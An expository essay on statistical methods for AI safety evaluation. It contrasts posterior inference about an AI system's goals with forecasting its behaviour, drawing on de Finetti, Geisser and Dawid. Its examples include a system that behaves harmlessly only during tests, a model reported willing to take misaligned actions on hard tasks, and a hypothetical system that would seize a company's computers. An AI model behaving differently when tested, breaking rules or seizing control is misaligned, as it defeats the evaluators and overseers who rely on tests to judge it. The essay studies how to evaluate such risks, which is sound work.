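# Forecasting what an AI system will do instead of inferring what it wants

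## What is the difference between inferring an AI system's goals and forecasting its behavior?

Before a developer releases an AI system, staff and outside evaluators give it tasks and record what it does. Some tasks are ordinary work, such as repairing a program, while others give the system a chance to do harm, such as by cheating or getting around a restriction. An evaluator can use the record to infer the system's goals and then predict its behavior from them, or she can forecast its behavior without having to infer its goals.

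A goal hypothesis is a claim about what a system is trying to bring about, from which its behavior should follow. Developers already publish conclusions about such hypotheses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its 2025 report on sabotage risk that it was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion, first from "prior expectations" based on experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and then from test results. A forecast of behavior is a claim about what the system will do, such as that it will try to cheat about once in the next 1,000 coding tasks of a certain sort. People can check how accurate that forecast was without settling what the system wants.

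### Two targets for the same evidence

Bayesian statistics, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule, has room for both projects. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, sets out the standard procedure in three steps. The evaluator lists some hypotheses and gives each a prior probability, her degree of belief before she sees the data. She then works out the likelihood of each hypothesis, meaning the probability that the data would have if that hypothesis were true. Last, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities. With *h* for a goal hypothesis and the vertical bar for "given", the rule is:

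p(h | data) = p(data | h) × p(h) / p(data)

This posterior is the target for an evaluator who wants to know what the system is after. An evaluator who wants to know what it will do needs the predictive distribution, the probabilities she gives to the system's next behavior, given everything observed so far. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, write it as an average over the posterior. For a finite list of goal hypotheses, the average is a sum:

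p(next behavior | data, situation) = Σₕ p(behavior | h, situation) × p(h | data)

To compute it, the evaluator takes each hypothesis in turn, asks how probable the behavior would be in the coming situation if that hypothesis were true, weights the answer by the hypothesis's posterior probability, and adds up. (The formula in this form assumes that, once *h* and the situation are fixed, the earlier observations carry no further information about the next one. Fortini and Petrone's version allows for cases where they do.)

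The goal is a latent variable here, meaning that nobody observes it but it helps explain or forecast what people do observe. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, argue that goals and beliefs are the most natural such variables for AI agents. They borrow an example in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. An observer who describes the bear that way can anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes.

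Still, *h* appears only inside the sum, so the resulting forecast does not specify a goal, and two evaluators with quite different hypotheses may arrive at the same forecast. Fortini and Petrone note that a forecaster can even skip the hypotheses and directly state how probable each observation is given the ones before it. They also warn that the predictive distribution expresses what the forecaster has learned from her information, and should not be read as a description of the mechanism that produces the next observation. For example, a forecast of 0.999 for harmless behavior does not mean that the system contains a mechanism that causes harmful behavior once in a thousand tries.

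### A thousand harmless tests

Suppose an evaluator considers only two hypotheses about an AI system's goals. Under A, the system is harmless everywhere, and under B, it is harmless only during tests. She gives A a prior probability of 0.9 and B a prior of 0.1. Under either hypothesis, the system has a 0.999 probability of behaving harmlessly on each test, which allows for accidents, and the tests are independent. She runs 1,000 tests, and the system behaves harmlessly in all of them.

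The probability of that result is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.368, under both A and B. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.331 for A and 0.037 for B, and rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.9 and 0.1 again. The tests therefore leave the probabilities of A and B unchanged. A million more tests would too, whether or not the system failed any, because a harmful act during a test has the same probability, 0.001, under both hypotheses.

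The forecast for test 1,001 is another matter:

0.999 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.999

If the two hypotheses are right about tests, this forecast is about as good as anyone could want. It also does not depend on the priors. A colleague who began with 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B would still hold those probabilities after the thousandth test. The two evaluators would make the same forecast for every test while disagreeing sharply about what the system wants.

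The evaluator's probabilities for A and B don't change because both hypotheses make her test results equally likely. Even a small difference would change them. Suppose B gave a slightly lower probability of harmless behavior on each test, 0.99. Then 1,000 harmless tests in a row would have a probability of only about 0.00004 under B, and observing them would lower B's posterior probability from 0.1 to about 0.000013. Evidence can distinguish two hypotheses only if they give different probabilities to something the evaluator observes. Without that change to B, the two hypotheses differ only in what they imply outside tests, where she has no observations.

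Bellot and colleagues construct such a tie for a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. They show that two models of the world, which could each be guiding the system's choices, predict exactly the same observations of patients' blood pressure and disease under each treatment. An observer cannot determine from any amount of such data which model the system uses, although the two models favor different treatments for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. Bellot and colleagues hold the system's goal fixed, so this tie concerns its beliefs. An evaluator who is unsure of both the goal and the beliefs has more possible explanations for the same record.

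### When every hypothesis is false

The truth might have been on the evaluator's list in the example, but for a real system it probably is not. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk document on Claude Mythos Preview that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had observed "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks". ("Misaligned" here means, roughly, contrary to what the developer intends.) A system that breaks rules when a task is hard enough, whether or not anyone is testing it, fits neither A nor B.

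Statisticians call this condition misspecification, meaning that none of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines it for a statistical model, which is a family of probability distributions with one member for each value of a parameter. The model is misspecified if no member of the family generated the data. Jewson regards misspecification as usual, while Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, say the model is false "in reality, always".

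More data will not generally help. As observations accumulate, the influence of the prior fades, but the effect of having the wrong list of hypotheses stays. Jewson reports that the posterior then settles on the member of the family closest to the process that generated the data. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(g, h) = average of log [ g(y) / p(y | h) ]

Here *g* is the true distribution of the data, and the average is over observations *y* drawn from it. The divergence is zero when *h* gives every observation its true probability, and large when *h* gives low probability to things that happen often. Gelman and Shalizi point out that if several false hypotheses tie for closest, the posterior can swing back and forth between them forever. They also note that the damage to what the scientist wanted to learn ranges from none to profound, depending on how the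 model is wrong.

One popular safeguard, which Jewson reviews, is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, so that the data count for less and the posterior stays more spread out. This can curb overconfidence in many problems, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of A and B, because their likelihoods remain equal at any power.

Suppose the system in the example actually acts harmfully in 2 percent of tests. After 1,000 tests, the evaluator has seen about 20 harmful acts, when she expected one under either hypothesis. Her posterior probability for A is still 0.9, because Bayes' rule compares A with B and the 20 failures count equally against each. The posterior therefore doesn't show that both hypotheses are wrong. She can see this by comparing her forecast of a 0.1 percent chance of harm per test with the observed rate, which is about 20 times as high.

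It is also unclear what her 0.9 means. On the usual reading, the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is true. Vassend shows that someone who knows all her hypotheses are false must then give each of them probability zero or break the axioms of probability, and that a hypothesis with probability zero is permanently ruled out. Yet scientists routinely give such hypotheses more than zero probability. They fit formulas that relate a storm's air pressure to its wind speed, though the formulas rest on physically impossible assumptions. They assign probabilities to family trees of languages, though the trees require each language to split instantly and its branches never to mix again.

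Adding a third hypothesis, "something else", does not solve the evaluator's problem. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, observes that she would have to give it nearly all her probability, leaving the hypotheses she can reason about near zero. "Something else" also does not imply a definite probability for a harmless test result, so she could not update on that result in the ordinary way.

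Philosophers and statisticians have interpreted the number in other ways. Vassend proposes that 0.9 on A can mean a probability of 0.9 that A is closer to the truth than the other hypotheses considered. Sprenger reads it as the degree of belief the evaluator would have in A if she supposed that one of the listed hypotheses was correct. Jewson favors a justification that doesn't appeal to truth. It treats the posterior as the best compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior, for anyone who accepts a particular way of measuring both.

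These readings make sense of much scientific practice, but they don't give a safety evaluator what she wanted. A and B fit her tests equally well, so a claim that A is closer to the truth must be about conditions she has not observed. And a belief that holds only on the supposition "A or B" is of limited use to someone who thinks both are probably false. Sprenger accepts a version of this point. He says an engineer can compute a cannonball's path while ignoring air resistance, but has to correct the result with judgment that often goes beyond the model. Engineers can base that judgment on many past shots, while an evaluator has much less to go on when she corrects a model of what an AI system wants.

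Forecasts can have the same problems, since the sum that produces them may include the same false hypotheses about the system's goals. Their advantage is that an evaluator can check them by stating a probability before a test and comparing it with the result. If her forecasts keep failing, she can change her method without first deciding which hypothesis was wrong.

### What predictivism means

Predictivism is the view that statistical inference is about forecasting observable events rather than learning hidden parameters. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975), the American statistician Seymour Geisser argues that statisticians had wrongly emphasized parameters and should emphasize observables instead. Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, quotes a shorter version from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who wanted his colleagues to concentrate on Roman letters, which usually stand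 for observations, rather than Greek letters, which usually stand for parameters. The blog post *Prediction isn’t everything, but everything is prediction* (2024) argues that students should learn that the goal of Bayesian modeling is the predictive distribution, and that the posterior over unobservable quantities is a step toward it.

Geisser did not deny that parameters are useful. He reserved the word "parameter" for quantities that nobody could observe even in principle. He counted estimating the speed of light as a kind of prediction, because people can measure it, though with some error. A goal inside an AI system might or might not be observable in principle. If researchers learned to read goals reliably from a system's internal workings, a statement about its goals would start to resemble a measurement. Predictivism therefore does not imply that AI systems have no goals, although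 some people who favor forecasting would stop talking about goals altogether.

Philosophers of science also use the word "predictivism" for an unrelated doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines it as the claim that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. William Whewell and John Stuart Mill argued over that claim in the nineteenth century. Taking either side of their dispute doesn't commit a person to agreeing or disagreeing with Geisser about parameters.

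A predictivist would have AI evaluators forecast a system's behavior, score the forecasts against what happens, and keep hypotheses about its goals only where they improve the forecasts. In the example with A and B, this approach gives the evaluator an excellent forecast for the next test but leaves them just as unsure as before about how the system will behave after testing ends. Can an evaluator who forecasts what a system will do, and leaves open what it wants, learn enough to judge whether it is safe in untested situations?

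## Why did de Finetti and Geisser put predictions before parameters?

The idea that forecasts come before parameters grew out of a dispute about what a probability is. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician and former actuary, held that a probability is one person's degree of belief in an event. In the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote in capitals that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". He meant that probabilities exist only as people's beliefs, and he compared the opposite view to belief in phlogiston and witches.

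### A probability as a price

De Finetti had already set out his alternative in lectures in Paris in 1935, which he published as *La prévision* (1937). He treated a probability as a betting rate. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if an AI system cheats on its next coding task, and nothing otherwise. The probability an evaluator assigns to cheating is the price, in dollars, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell that ticket, so a price of three cents means a probability of 0.03.

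If she pays 10 cents for a ticket on cheating and 95 cents for a ticket on no cheating, she has spent $1.05 on a pair that will pay one dollar whatever the system does, so she is certain to lose five cents. De Finetti called a person's prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. The ordinary rules of probability, including Bayes' rule, follow from requiring prices to be coherent.

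People who dislike stating probabilities often reveal them through prices. In *Bayesianism*, de Finetti (1974) retells Lindley's story about a chemical engineer who would not put a number on the chance that his process would fail. Lindley asked what the engineer would pay for a device that made the process certain to work, and after some bargaining they settled on 750 dollars. The engineer knew what a failure would cost, so his price implied a probability of failure, which would be about 1 percent if the cost were 75,000 dollars.

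A bet also needs an event that someone can check. De Finetti gives examples such as the loss of a particular ship on its next voyage or a particular student's success in an exam. Nobody could settle a ticket that pays a dollar if an AI system secretly wants power, unless the two parties first agreed on what observation would count as proof, and then they would be betting on the observation. De Finetti preferred predictions because he thought that a probability has a clear meaning when it concerns something people can observe, and that a probability for anything else is justified only if it helps predict what they can observe.

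### Exchangeable observations

A forecaster who gives up hidden parameters still has to explain why past tests should affect her forecast for the next one. The usual explanation uses a parameter, such as a coin's fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. The tosses are independent given that chance, and they gradually reveal it. De Finetti wanted to explain the same learning using only probabilities of observable events.

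He did it with a judgment about order. Suppose an evaluator plans three tests of an AI system and writes 1 for a harmful act and 0 for harmless behavior. There are eight possible records, from 000 to 111. She judges the tests exchangeable if she thinks their order carries no information, so that every reordering of a record is equally probable. The records 100, 010 and 001 then have the same probability as one another, and so do 110, 101 and 011. (De Finetti first called such observations "equivalent". The word "exchangeable" comes from the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet.)

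To complete her forecast, she only has to say how probable each total is. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/4 to each possible number of harmful acts, from zero to three. The records 000 and 111 then have probability 1/4 each, and the other six have probability 1/12 each. Before any tests, her probability of harm on the first test is 1/2, the sum of the probabilities of the four records that begin with 1.

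If the first two tests both show harm, only the records 110 and 111 remain possible. Their probabilities were 1/12 and 1/4, so her probability of harm on the third test is now:

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

Her forecast has risen from 1/2 to 3/4, and she has not mentioned a hidden tendency to cause harm. If she had treated the tests as independent, with a probability of 1/2 each, seeing two harmful acts would not have changed her forecast for the third test. As Fortini and Petrone explain, exchangeable observations depend on each other in the forecaster's probabilities because she learns something about the rest from each one, even if none of them physically affects another.

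A judgment of exchangeability therefore depends on what the forecaster knows. An evaluator who learns that the developer retrained the system between the second and third tests should probably drop the judgment. An evaluator who mixes coding tasks with requests for medical advice might treat tasks as exchangeable within each group but not across the two, which statisticians call partial exchangeability. De Finetti suggests treating tosses of several coins the same way, as long as the forecaster knows which coin produced each result. A forecaster cannot tell from the tests alone whether tests and later use of an AI system belong in one exchangeable sequence.

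### What the representation theorem shows

De Finetti then proved that the two explanations of learning lead to the same forecasts. Suppose someone judges an infinite sequence of yes/no observations exchangeable. Statisticians call each "yes" a success, even if it is a harmful act. By de Finetti's representation theorem, her probability for any particular record of *n* observations with *k* successes must have the form:

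P(k successes in a given order of n) = ∫₀¹ q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) dF(q)

Here *q* is a number between zero and one, and *F* is a probability distribution over its possible values. The expression q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) is the probability that record would have if every observation were an independent trial with chance *q* of success. The integral averages this probability over all values of *q*, weighted by *F*.

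This has the same form as the average over goal hypotheses that an evaluator can use to forecast behavior, with *q* in place of *h*. But that evaluator has to propose hypotheses and give them priors before she can forecast, whereas de Finetti's forecaster starts by judging that the order of the observations doesn't matter, and *q* and *F* follow from her forecasts. Anyone who judges the sequence exchangeable in this way will forecast as if there were a hidden chance *q* she was uncertain about, whether or not she believes it exists.

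The word "infinite" matters because the forecaster has to be willing to extend her judgment of exchangeability to any number of further observations. Exchangeability over a fixed number of draws isn't enough. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both without putting the first one back. Red then black and black then red each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But drawing two reds or two blacks is impossible, and no average over values of *q* can rule out both, because every value of *q* gives some probability to at least one of them.

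The theorem also implies that a coherent forecaster who finds the sequence exchangeable must be certain that the proportion of successes will settle down to some limit. *F* is her distribution for that limit. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), Philip Dawid, a British statistician who built on de Finetti's work, points out that her certainty does not guarantee that the actual sequence has a limit. A limiting proportion also need not cause the individual results. A city may have a stable proportion of rainy days without any hidden quantity that makes each day rainy or dry.

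De Finetti's approach could puzzle readers who had learned Bayesian statistics in the usual way. In *A Conversation with Eugenio Regazzini* (Lijoi and Prünster, 2011), Regazzini, an Italian statistician, recalls writing his thesis on Bayesian testing in the 1960s and not seeing how de Finetti's papers connected with the Bayesian work in English-language journals, because de Finetti had rebuilt the standard scheme of priors and posteriors to suit his approach to prediction.

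### The rule of succession

The simplest choice of *F* is a uniform one, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of *q*. The integral then has a known value:

∫₀¹ q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) dq = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

To forecast the next observation after *k* successes in *n*, divide the probability of the record with one more success by the probability of the record so far:

[(k + 1)! (n − k)! / (n + 2)!] / [k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

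This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1,000 harmless tests, it gives a probability of 1/1,002, or about 0.001, for harm on the next one. After two harmful acts in two tests, it gives 3/4, the same answer as in the example with three tests. The answers match because the evaluator there gave equal probability to every total, and a uniform *F* does the same for any number of tests. Dawid notes that in the eighteenth century Thomas Bayes started from the judgment that every number of successes was equally probable and derived the uniform prior from it.

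A forecaster should use the rule only if she agrees with the forecasts that it implies, including a probability of 1/2 for harm on the very first test. Few people would expect that of a commercial AI system. A more flexible rule lets her choose her first forecast, *p₀*, and a weight *c* for it:

probability of success on the next observation = (c × p₀ + k) / (c + n)

*A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for observations of any kind, not just successes and failures. The rule of succession is the case with *p₀* = 1/2 and *c* = 2. The weight *c* is the number of observations needed for the record to count as much as the forecaster's initial forecast *p₀*. If she starts at 0.001 with a weight of 1,000, then 1,000 harmless tests bring her forecast of harm down to 0.0005. A colleague who starts at 1/2 with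 the same weight would still be at 0.25 after the same tests.

So a forecaster who doesn't state a prior is still making assumptions. Berti and colleagues point out that, for exchangeable observations, a complete set of forecasting rules determines exactly one prior, just as a prior determines the rules, so she can start with whichever is easier to think about. De Finetti recommends moving between them, since no probability is more basic than another. For example, a person who cannot say how likely she finds a claim to an extraordinary ability may be able to say how many successes in a row would make her think it as likely true as false, and she can work backward from that number to her initial probability. He criticized logicians who treated (k + 1)/(n + 2) as a general law of induction without asking whose opinion it expressed.

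### An urn with nothing hidden in it

De Finetti uses two urns to show how little a parameter may stand for. The first has fixed contents. Someone picks it at random from a large collection in which every proportion of red and black balls is equally common, then repeatedly draws a ball, notes its color and puts it back. The proportion of red balls, *q*, is unknown but real, since anyone could find it by opening the urn and counting. After *k* red balls in *n* draws, the probability of red on the next draw is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

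The other is a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, the experimenter returns the ball and adds another of the same color. After *n* draws, *k* of them red, the urn holds n + 2 balls, of which k + 1 are red. Counting the balls therefore gives the same probability of red on the next draw, (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The contents change after every draw, but the order of the results still makes no difference. The probability of red, red, black is:

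1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The probability of black, red, red is:

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

A fixed urn with a uniform prior also gives each order a probability of 1/12. Any given record of draws is equally probable under either urn, so someone who sees only the colors of the balls cannot tell which urn they came from, however many are drawn.

Suppose she sees 700 reds in 1,000 draws from the Pólya urn and analyzes them as draws from a fixed one. Her posterior for *q* will center near 0.70, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The urn contained one ball of each color when she started, and its present contents result from the draws she recorded, so she hasn't discovered a hidden fact, though it looks as if she has. At most, *q* stands for the proportion that the urn would approach if the draws went on forever. De Finetti calls such a parameter "mythical" and compares it to an old picture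 of death in which the Fates draw a ball for each person every year, from an urn with more black balls for older people. The picture can help someone work with a mortality table, but the urn isn't real.

Similarly, an evaluator's posterior over an AI system's goals could settle firmly on one hypothesis and yield good forecasts even if no goal inside the system produces the behavior. An AI agent that keeps notes on its past work is roughly like the Pólya urn. If it tends to repeat whatever its notes describe, a few early choices could grow into a stable habit, which an observer might mistake for a goal the system had from the start.

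De Finetti's example leaves open the possibility that AI systems have real goals. He accepted that when an urn's contents are fixed, the proportion of red balls in it is a fact. Two processes that produce the same records may also behave differently after someone interferes with them. Suppose a fixed urn and a Pólya urn have each given 90 reds in 100 draws, so that the forecast of red is 91/102, or about 0.89, for both. If the experimenter now restores each urn to the contents it had before the first draw, the forecast stays at 0.89 for the fixed urn, whose contents never changed, but falls to 1/2 for the Pólya urn. A forecaster who doesn't know which urn she has can't make a sound forecast after the reset by extending the old record.

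### Geisser and the cost of plugging in an estimate

De Finetti was interested mainly in the foundations of probability, while Geisser wanted to change what statisticians did every day. Geisser thought that most statistical problems called for a prediction. A doctor with results from a drug trial usually needs to know how her next patients will respond, and a manufacturer needs to know how many of the next batch of parts will fail. A statistician who gives them only an estimate of a parameter has left out the last step, the prediction, and nobody can compare the estimate directly with what happens.

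Geisser also had a historical explanation for the attention to parameters. Astronomers and physicists often measure the same thing several times, and they naturally treat each reading as a true value plus an error. The parameter is that true value, such as the position of a star or the weight of an object. Statisticians applied the same model to subjects where the observations vary but may have no true value behind them. According to Berti and colleagues, prediction was probably the most common form of statistical inference until the start of the twentieth century, when statisticians turned to estimating and testing parameters.

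He recommended the predictive distribution, or predictive density when the observations are measurements on a continuous scale. It averages over the possible values of the parameter. Fortini and Petrone contrast this with plugging in an estimate, a common shortcut in which the statistician forecasts as if the estimate were exactly right.

After 1,000 harmless tests, the most obvious estimate of the rate of harmful acts is zero. Plugging it in would make harm impossible forever. A more cautious evaluator might use the rule of succession to estimate the rate as 1/1,002, which gives her a sensible forecast for the next test. But suppose she needs a forecast for the next 1,000 tests together. If she plugs in 1/1,002 as the exact rate for all of them, the probability of no harm is:

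(1,001/1,002)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

The predictive distribution gives a different answer, because each further harmless test would lower the forecast of harm for the one after it. The probabilities of harmless behavior are 1,001/1,002 on the next test, 1,002/1,003 on the one after that, and so on. When she multiplies them, almost everything cancels:

1,001/1,002 × 1,002/1,003 × … × 2,000/2,001 = 1,001/2,001 ≈ 0.50

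Under both forecasts, she expects about one harmful act in the 1,000 tests, but the predictive distribution gives a higher probability both to no harmful acts and to many. The probability of five or more is about 3.1 percent under the predictive distribution and 0.4 percent with the plugged-in rate. The true rate may be well above the estimate, which would make many harmful acts more likely. Someone who plugs in the estimate ignores that possibility and so underestimates the probability of the outcome that would worry a safety evaluator most.

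The same effect occurs with measurements. Suppose a statistician knows how much individual readings vary but not their average, has four readings, and uses a flat prior for the average. Her predictive density for the fifth reading has a standard deviation about 12 percent larger than that of individual readings, because it also includes her uncertainty about the average. With hundreds of readings, the two methods give nearly the same result.

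### The parameter as a summary of the completed record

Interest in the predictive approach has grown again, partly because of machine learning. Many modern algorithms forecast well but have parameters that nobody can interpret individually. Fortini and Petrone think predictive methods are especially attractive in such settings. They show how to read some step-by-step learning algorithms as Bayesian forecasting rules, which lets a statistician quantify the uncertainty in the algorithms' results.

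A forecaster who states her forecasting rules directly still commits herself to a single probability distribution for the whole sequence (the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem). Berti and colleagues list several advantages of this approach, such as assigning probabilities only to things people can observe. They also admit that choosing good rules may be as hard as choosing a prior.

Exchangeability makes the forecasting rules harder to choose, because they must satisfy two conditions that Fortini and Petrone set out. The forecast must depend on how often each result has occurred, not on when, and the forecaster must give the next two results the same probability in either order. Suppose she gives harm a probability of 0.5 on the first test, 0.9 on the second if the first showed harm, and 0.5 on the second if it did not. A harmful result followed by a harmless one then has a probability of 0.05, while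 the reverse order has a probability of 0.25, so the rules violate exchangeability even though each looks reasonable alone.

In *Martingale Posterior Distributions* (2023), the statisticians Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker used the predictive approach to reinterpret the posterior. They reasoned that a person who had every observation could calculate a parameter such as an average or a rate, and so would have no uncertainty about it. Someone's uncertainty therefore comes from the observations she is missing, and she can measure it by simulating them.

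Suppose an evaluator has seen no harm in 1,000 tests and forecasts with the rule of succession. She simulates test 1,001, giving harm a probability of 1/1,002, and adds the result to her record. She then recalculates the forecast from the longer record, simulates test 1,002, and continues for many thousands of tests. At the end, she writes down the proportion of tests that showed harm. She repeats the whole procedure many times, starting each time from the 1,000 real results. The collection of final proportions is her martingale posterior for the rate of harm. In this example, about 95 percent of these proportions are below 0.3 percent.

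The simulation works like a Pólya urn that starts with one ball for harm and 1,001 balls for harmless behavior. It produces the same posterior that she would get from a uniform prior and Bayes' rule, although she never stated a prior. "Martingale" means that her forecasts must not drift in a direction she could predict. For example, after one harmless test, the rule of succession gives a 1/3 probability of harm. The next test will raise that forecast to 1/2 with probability 1/3 or lower it to 1/4 with probability 2/3, so her expected forecast is still 1/3. Fong, Holmes and Walker require only that, at any point, the forecaster gives the same forecast for every future observation, which is a weaker condition than full exchangeability. Berti and colleagues report that rules meeting this condition are much easier to construct than exchangeable ones.

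On this reading, a parameter is a summary of the completed record, and a posterior expresses uncertainty about the missing part. An AI system's goal would then be a summary of everything the system does, including in situations nobody has seen yet. Two hypotheses about its goals would differ only if they implied different behavior in some situation.

So if an evaluator's two hypotheses about a system's goals differ only in what they predict outside tests, she has to forecast behavior outside tests to get a posterior over those goals. The posterior will be only as good as that forecast. She can't then use a claim about goals as independent support for the forecast, because she derived the claim from it.

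### Parameters that matter in their own right

Many scientists would object that this order is backward. An engineer who estimates a beam's strength wants to know about the beam itself. She would not accept that its strength is only a summary of what happens under future loads, because the strength explains why the beam holds today and would collapse under twice the load. People who think that AI systems have goals may feel the same way about goals. If a goal causes a system's behavior, then the behavior is evidence of the goal, and a developer who wants to change the behavior would do well to find the cause.

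Supporters of the predictive approach accept much of this. Fortini and Petrone say that parameters can be interpretable even when they aren't strictly observable, and that inference about them is a core problem of statistics. They claim only that prediction comes first in the foundations. Berti and colleagues add that a prior often contains useful information about the process that generates the data.

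A predictivist can reply that an engineer could measure the beam's strength by loading it until it breaks. Geisser would have counted that as a prediction, just as he did with the speed of light. Causes also make a difference to what happens under some condition. The contents of the two urns mattered because the forecasts differed after the reset. Someone who learned which urn she had would make better forecasts, so a predictivist has good reason to want to know.

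This reply answers the charge that predictivists cannot care about causes, but it does less to show that they can manage without hypotheses about causes. The forecaster who gives a probability of 1/2 for the Pólya urn after its reset has no earlier resets to go on, so she relies on a belief about how the urn works. De Finetti's theory lets her state the number directly, but it is hard to see how she would have arrived at it without that belief.

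Suppose an AI system would seize control of a company's computers if it had the chance, but never gets the chance. Its actual record is identical to that of a system that would leave the computers alone. If a goal is a summary of the actual record, the two systems have the same goal, which most people would find hard to accept. De Finetti could state the difference because he interpreted a conditional probability as the price of a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. An evaluator can therefore give a probability of 0.2 that the system would seize control if it had the chance, and mean something definite by it. But if the chance never comes, she gets her money back and never learns whether 0.2 was a good price.

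De Finetti's requirement of coherence doesn't help with that, because it rules out only conflicts among a person's own probabilities. Suppose an AI system cheats on every second task, starting with the first. After 1,000 tasks and 500 cheats, an evaluator who is certain that the tasks are exchangeable and uses the rule of succession will give a probability of exactly 1/2 to cheating on task 1,001. Anyone who looks at the order of the results can see that the system is due to cheat on that task. Yet the evaluator is coherent, and as the record grows, her posterior only becomes more concentrated around a rate of one half. Dawid admired de Finetti's logic but took this sort of worry seriously. He thought that a theory of personal probability would remain a branch of psychology until it included some way of comparing people's probabilities with what happens.

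## How does Dawid's prequential approach judge forecasts?

Dawid found his methods for comparing probabilities with events mostly outside statistics. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he recalls regular meetings in the 1970s where doctors and statisticians discussed how to get the most out of medical tests. Their discussions of probabilistic predictions made him wonder when such numbers have any bearing on what people want to know. He later found that meteorologists had more sensible ways of judging forecasts than statisticians did. Hearing de Finetti lecture in London also influenced him, and he came away asking why anyone should make inferences about an unknown average if nobody will ever learn whether they were right.

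In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) named his proposal the prequential approach, combining "predictive" and "sequential". Geisser and others had already urged statisticians to make predictions, but Dawid thought prediction was all they should be doing.

### From a method to a list of forecasts

Dawid's prequential approach uses a method's past forecasts to judge how well it will forecast in the future. As Dawid describes it in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, an evaluator puts her observations in order and forecasts the first one. She uses the result to forecast the next, and continues to the end of the record. She must fix each forecast before she sees the outcome, and she grades the method by comparing its forecasts with the outcomes. She can also replay an old record this way, as long as the method never uses later results to forecast earlier ones.

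A forecasting system is any rule that turns the record so far into probabilities for the next observation. A simple one gives the same probability, such as 0.02, before every session with an AI system. An evaluator could also use a statistical model and re-estimate its parameter after each session, average the forecasts of several hypotheses about the system's goals, or keep several models and always use the one with the best record so far. Dawid also counts a weather forecaster who announces a probability each day without following an explicit rule.

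Under the weak prequential principle in Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* (1999), a forecaster's grade should depend only on the forecasts she issued and the outcomes that followed. It should not depend on how she made the forecasts or on what she would have said if events had gone differently. This condition lets one procedure grade forecasts made in different ways.

Some natural-looking tests break this rule. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a probability of 0.05 to misbehavior in session 50, then lowers it to 0.01 after 49 harmless sessions. A critic who grades her by comparing the outcome of session 50 with 0.05 breaks the rule, because the forecast she issued for that session was 0.01, and nobody could work out the 0.05 from the forecasts she issued.

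A drawback of the principle is that it ignores how a forecaster would have responded to different outcomes. Suppose two evaluators both give a 0.01 probability of failure before each of 100 sessions, and no failure occurs. After a single failure, one would have jumped to 0.5 and the other would have stayed at 0.01. They get the same grade, although most people would want to know which of them to rely on after a failure.

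### Good forecasts from wrong parameters

Dawid treats a forecasting system as a black box and says he is interested only in its performance, not in the truth or beauty of the theory behind it. His procedure doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. In one of his examples, a statistician gets every parameter wrong and still forecasts well.

Suppose a developer could train an AI system many times, with small random differences between the training runs. The trained systems' levels, meaning their average scores on a set of tasks, vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. Each system's scores on individual tasks vary around its own level with a standard deviation of 5. The evaluator sees only one system, whose level is 70.

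In the full model, the scores have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of about 11.2. Their correlation with one another is 0.8, because scores from the same system share its level. From her one long sequence, the evaluator estimates an average of 70, a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of zero. More data from the same system will never correct these estimates. But her forecast for the next task, 70 give or take 5, is as good as that of someone who knows all the true values in the full model.

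Her forecasts are good for the sequence she has been watching, but they might not hold if the developer trained the system again, because the new system's level could easily be 55.

*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) applies Dawid's ideas to banking. It likewise recommends that a bank ask whether a model has done the job it was built for, rather than whether the model is correct.

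### Checking forecasts against frequencies

An evaluator can grade forecasts on their own or against a rival's. To grade them on their own, she can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. She collects all the occasions on which the forecaster said 10 percent, sees whether the event happened about one time in ten, and repeats this for the other stated probabilities. Dawid did this for a forecaster in Chicago who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976, and the probabilities matched the frequencies closely.

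With fewer forecasts, some mismatch is bound to occur by chance. Dawid measures it with a statistic that needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. Write *x* = 1 if the event happened and *x* = 0 if it did not, and *p* for the forecast probability:

Z = Σ(x − p) / √Σp(1 − p)

The numerator is the number of events that occurred minus the number the forecaster expected. The denominator is how much these two numbers would typically differ if the forecasts were right.

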